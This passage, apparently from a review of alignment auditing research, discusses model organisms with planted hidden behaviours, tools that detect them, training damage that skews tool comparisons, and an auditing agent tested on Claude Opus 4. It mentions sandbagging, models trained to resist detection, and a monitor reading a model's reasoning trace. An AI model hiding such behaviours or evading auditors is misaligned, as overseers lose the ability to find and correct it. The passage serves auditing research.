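Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. The red team usually trains them in with a small amount of specialised data, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an auditor can detect traces of such training by comparing the model's activations with those of its original version. A tendency that develops gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely through the parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of AuditBench.

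Planted behaviours may also be unusually hard to find, because red teams train their models to resist detection. Taylor and colleagues note that this represents a dishonest developer better than it represents behaviour that arises by accident. A model that sandbags without having been trained to might, for example, write its reasons in its reasoning trace, where a monitor could read them.

Training a model to have a planted behaviour can damage it in ways that distort comparisons of auditing tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 published models with planted decision rules. The models' general conversation scored 86% as high as the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In another collection, two models each showed their planted behaviour in 71% of cases, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary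 conversation.

Wang and colleagues then tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. Across 19 models, it recovered planted behaviours better from those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore make this tool look worse than it is, while the marks left by specialised training make other tools look better. The correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the poorer recovery, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. In AuditBench, too, the training method changed success rates for the same 14 behaviours.

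Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and picks out worrying ones for people to review. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4 before release, the agent also found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. Conversation alone can therefore expose tendencies that arise in ordinary training, but Anthropic has no list of Claude's real tendencies, so it can't count the ones the agent missed.
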